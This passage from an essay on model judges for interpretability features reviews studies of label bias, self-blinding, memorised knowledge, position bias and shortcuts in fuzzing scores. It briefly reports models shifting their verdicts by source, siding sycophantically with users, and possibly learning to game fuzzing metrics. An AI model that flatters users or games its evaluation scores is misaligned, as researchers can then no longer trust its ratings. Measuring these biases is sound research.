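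A label can also change how a model interprets the task. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, had four models rate their agreement with 4,800 statements on social and political topics. DeepSeek Reasoner rated its agreement with a statement supporting Taiwan's independence at 85% when the statement was attributed to "a person" and at 0% when it was attributed to "a person from China". Its explanation for the 0% was that the statement conflicted with the One-China principle, which it expected a Chinese person to support. Similarly, a model told that an item is a neuron might rate it by what neurons are usually like.

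However, source labels sometimes affect people more than they affect models. Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026), in *Label Over Logic?*, asked 505 people and three models to rate the logic of news comments. People rated comments containing fallacies 2.40 out of 5 on average when they saw no source, but 3.35 when the comments were labelled as written by a human. The models' ratings hardly changed with the label.

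One possible reason is that a logical fallacy, unlike literary style, is something definite for a model to find. If so, model judges should be less biased when they count how many snippets fit a description than when they rate a feature's overall clarity. None of these experiments tested this prediction or used labels such as "new SAE" and "standard SAE".

### Telling a model to ignore what it has seen

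A researcher might leave the method's name in the prompt and tell the model to ignore it. Christian and Mazor (2026) tested this kind of instruction on two older models, Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4.1, in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*. They wrote 65 scenarios that called for a yes-or-no decision about a person, such as whether to approve a loan, and varied the person's race and gender. They also recorded each model's answer to a version of each scenario without those details.

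The table shows how far, on average, the models' answers were from their own blinded answers, measured as the change in the log-odds of "yes". A value of 1.34 means the odds changed by a factor of about 3.8.

| What the model received | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Race and gender, no instruction | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| An instruction to ignore them | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| A question about what it would decide if it didn't know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
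| A version without them, shown after the original | 3.81 | 7.25 |

Every instruction moved the answers further from the blinded ones. But the instructions also partly reduced the average advantage of some groups over others, so someone who looked only at group averages might have concluded that they helped. In a comparison of two SAEs, an instruction to ignore the method's name could shrink the gap between the averages while making the ratings of individual features worse.

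Christian and Mazor then showed each model the answer that a fresh copy of itself had given to the version without race and gender. The models usually adopted it. Their answers were closer to the blinded answers than when they had received no instruction, and no group had a significant advantage.

The models were less reliable when they had to arrange the blinding themselves. GPT-4.1 could send a question to a fresh copy of itself, but did so in at most 35% of cases. When it was told to ignore race and gender, a third of the questions it sent revealed the person's gender through pronouns. In a separate test on disputes between a user and another person, both models followed the blinded copy more often when it sided with the user. It is therefore safer for a program to remove the name and for the team to use the blinded copy's answer directly, since the unblinded model adds nothing to a feature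 rating.

### What a model remembers

A model can also recognise an item and recall what others have written about it. Cuccarese (2026), in *Epistemic Blinding*, asked Claude to rank the 20 best drug targets among 100 genes, using only a table of measurements. One version of the table used the genes' real names and the other used codes such as "Gene_088". For colorectal cancer, Claude ranked the well-known cancer gene KRAS first when the gene was named and fifth when it was coded. With the name visible, Claude justified the ranking by citing existing drugs, which were not in the table.

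Across four cancers, hiding the gene names changed an average of 16% of the top 20 genes. The lists made with and without names both included every gene in the table that approved drugs already target. In a second test, Claude picked 20 good-value stocks from about 500 companies, and hiding the ticker symbols changed 35% of its picks.

These percentages probably overstate the effect of the names, because a model may give different rankings for the same prompt. Cuccarese ran each cancer comparison only once. The stock test had five repeats, but each compared a named list with a coded one. Comparing two coded lists would show how much the picks change by chance. Chance is unlikely to explain all the changes, because two companies rose in four of the five repeats when their symbols were visible.

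The experiment also doesn't show that the blinded rankings were better. KRAS is a workable drug target, and that fact is useful, but a study of whether the measurements alone point to KRAS needs a judge that isn't using it. Interpretability has the same problem when a model judges a famous circuit, since Claude could recite the published roles of some of the circuit's parts without seeing any results.

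### Does the judge answer the question?

A perfectly blinded model may still judge something other than what the researcher asked about. Vu and colleagues tested this with six model judges and 309 questions about images from computer-vision papers. Each question named a criterion, such as sharpness. When they replaced the criterion with "Which output is better overall?", the judges kept 86% to 97% of their accuracy.

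Those percentages make the criterion look less important than it was, because a judge would get 32% of questions right by guessing. The judges kept between 54% and 93% of their accuracy above chance. The criterion and overall quality may also often favour the same image. Vu and colleagues propose a better test for future work, using pairs in which one image is sharper and the other is better overall.

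The order of the images also affected the judges' answers. When the team rotated the options through every position, the judges chose the same image each time on only 20.4% to 64.7% of questions, compared with 13.8% for random choices. The most accurate judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was also the most consistent. Its accuracy barely changed when the team mirrored the images, which is some evidence that it was not recalling the published figures. With blank images, the accuracy of all six judges fell to about chance, so they were using the pictures.

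A language model that rates features could have similar problems. It might give a high score to 20 well-written snippets on related topics even if the highlighted words have nothing in common. Researchers can test for this by moving the highlights to random words and checking whether the score falls. They can also show the snippets in several orders and average the scores.

### When the test gives away its answers

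Many automated scores come from *fuzzing*, in which a model decides whether the marked words in a text fit an explanation, as in Heap and colleagues' study. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined 1,001 stored fuzzing runs from Neuronpedia, a public website of feature dashboards. Texts that did not activate the feature had an average of 3.6 marks, and those that did had 1.9. A simple program that counted the marks, and knew how many each non-activating text carried, scored 0.969 without reading any explanations. The language models that had read them scored 0.838. (On this scale, 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.)

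A program without that extra information still scored higher than the language models on 500 new features (0.902 versus 0.844). So a high fuzzing score on these data is not, by itself, evidence of a good explanation.

Chen found no sign that the language models were counting marks, and removing the clue left the score of the one model retested unchanged. Chen also did not find that published rankings of features or SAEs were wrong. But a stronger judge, or one that developers train on such scores, might learn the shortcut. Researchers can guard against this by giving both kinds of text the same pattern of marks and by testing the judge with explanations that belong to other features. In one of Chen's tests without these clues, a model's predictions of feature activity correlated with the actual activity at 0.331 when it read the real explanation and at 0.013 when it read a shuffled one.

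### What to hide from a model judge

The prompt should leave out everything that a blinded dashboard hides from human raters, along with phrases such as "our new method" and the names of well-known people or laboratories. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), a model rated an item higher when the prompt named Elon Musk or Peter Thiel as a backer than when it named an unknown person.

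To keep the judge from recalling published findings, the prompt should not identify the network or give the original index numbers of its features and attention heads. The judge should also have no web access. These steps may not be enough for a famous circuit.

The hypothesis is harder to hide because it may be part of the task. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) had Claude Haiku search a set of neurons for those related to apology and distress. This is a sensible way to find examples, but it can't show that a judge would have noticed the theme without a hint. To test that, researchers would have to ask the model to describe each neuron in a fresh session before mentioning apology or distress.

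The snippets themselves should usually stay intact. *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models* (2026) found that replacing names with placeholders can badly impair a model's ability to combine information from several sources. A judge could hardly recognise a feature for Michael Jordan if "Person 1" replaced his name in every snippet.

Checking the blind is easier with models than with people. One session can rate the dashboards and a fresh one can guess whether each shows a feature or a neuron, so the guessing doesn't influence the ratings. An experiment that swaps the SAEs' labels is also easier because a model can quickly supply the thousands of ratings the experiment may need, though the result would measure that model's bias rather than a researcher's.

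### Where human ratings are still needed

Models can do much of the work on tasks with a known answer, such as predicting which texts activate a feature. Their scores on the intruder task tracked human scores closely. In *C²R*, replacing GPT-5-mini with GPT-5 gave similar results, with correlations above 0.81. Models are also useful for screening thousands of features and finding dashboards that deserve a closer look.

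Blinded people are still needed when the claim is that people can understand a feature, when the rubric is new and when two methods score nearly the same. They don't have to rate everything. Suppose a model passes 80% of 5,000 features from a new SAE and 70% of 5,000 from an old one. People then rate a random 200 from each, and the team corrects the model's figures:

corrected share = model's share of all features + (people's share − model's share in the sample)

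If people pass 10 percentage points fewer of the new SAE's sampled features than the model does, and 2 points fewer of the old one's, the corrected pass rates are 70% for the new SAE and 68% for the old one. The new SAE's lead shrinks from 10 points to 2. A study that used only model ratings would have reported a 10-point lead with a very narrow confidence interval, because collecting 10,000 ratings reduces random error but not bias.

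The model's ratings may also add less precision than you would expect from so many ratings. If people and the model disagree on 15% of the sampled features, the 95% interval for the corrected lead is about 8 points either way, compared with about 9 from the human ratings alone. The model's ratings would add more precision if they agreed more closely with people's.

The human judges must not see the model's verdicts before giving their own. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) warns that people who check a model's labels can start agreeing passively, especially when tired. It suggests inserting some deliberately wrong labels to see whether the checkers notice. For the correction above, showing people only the dashboards is simpler.
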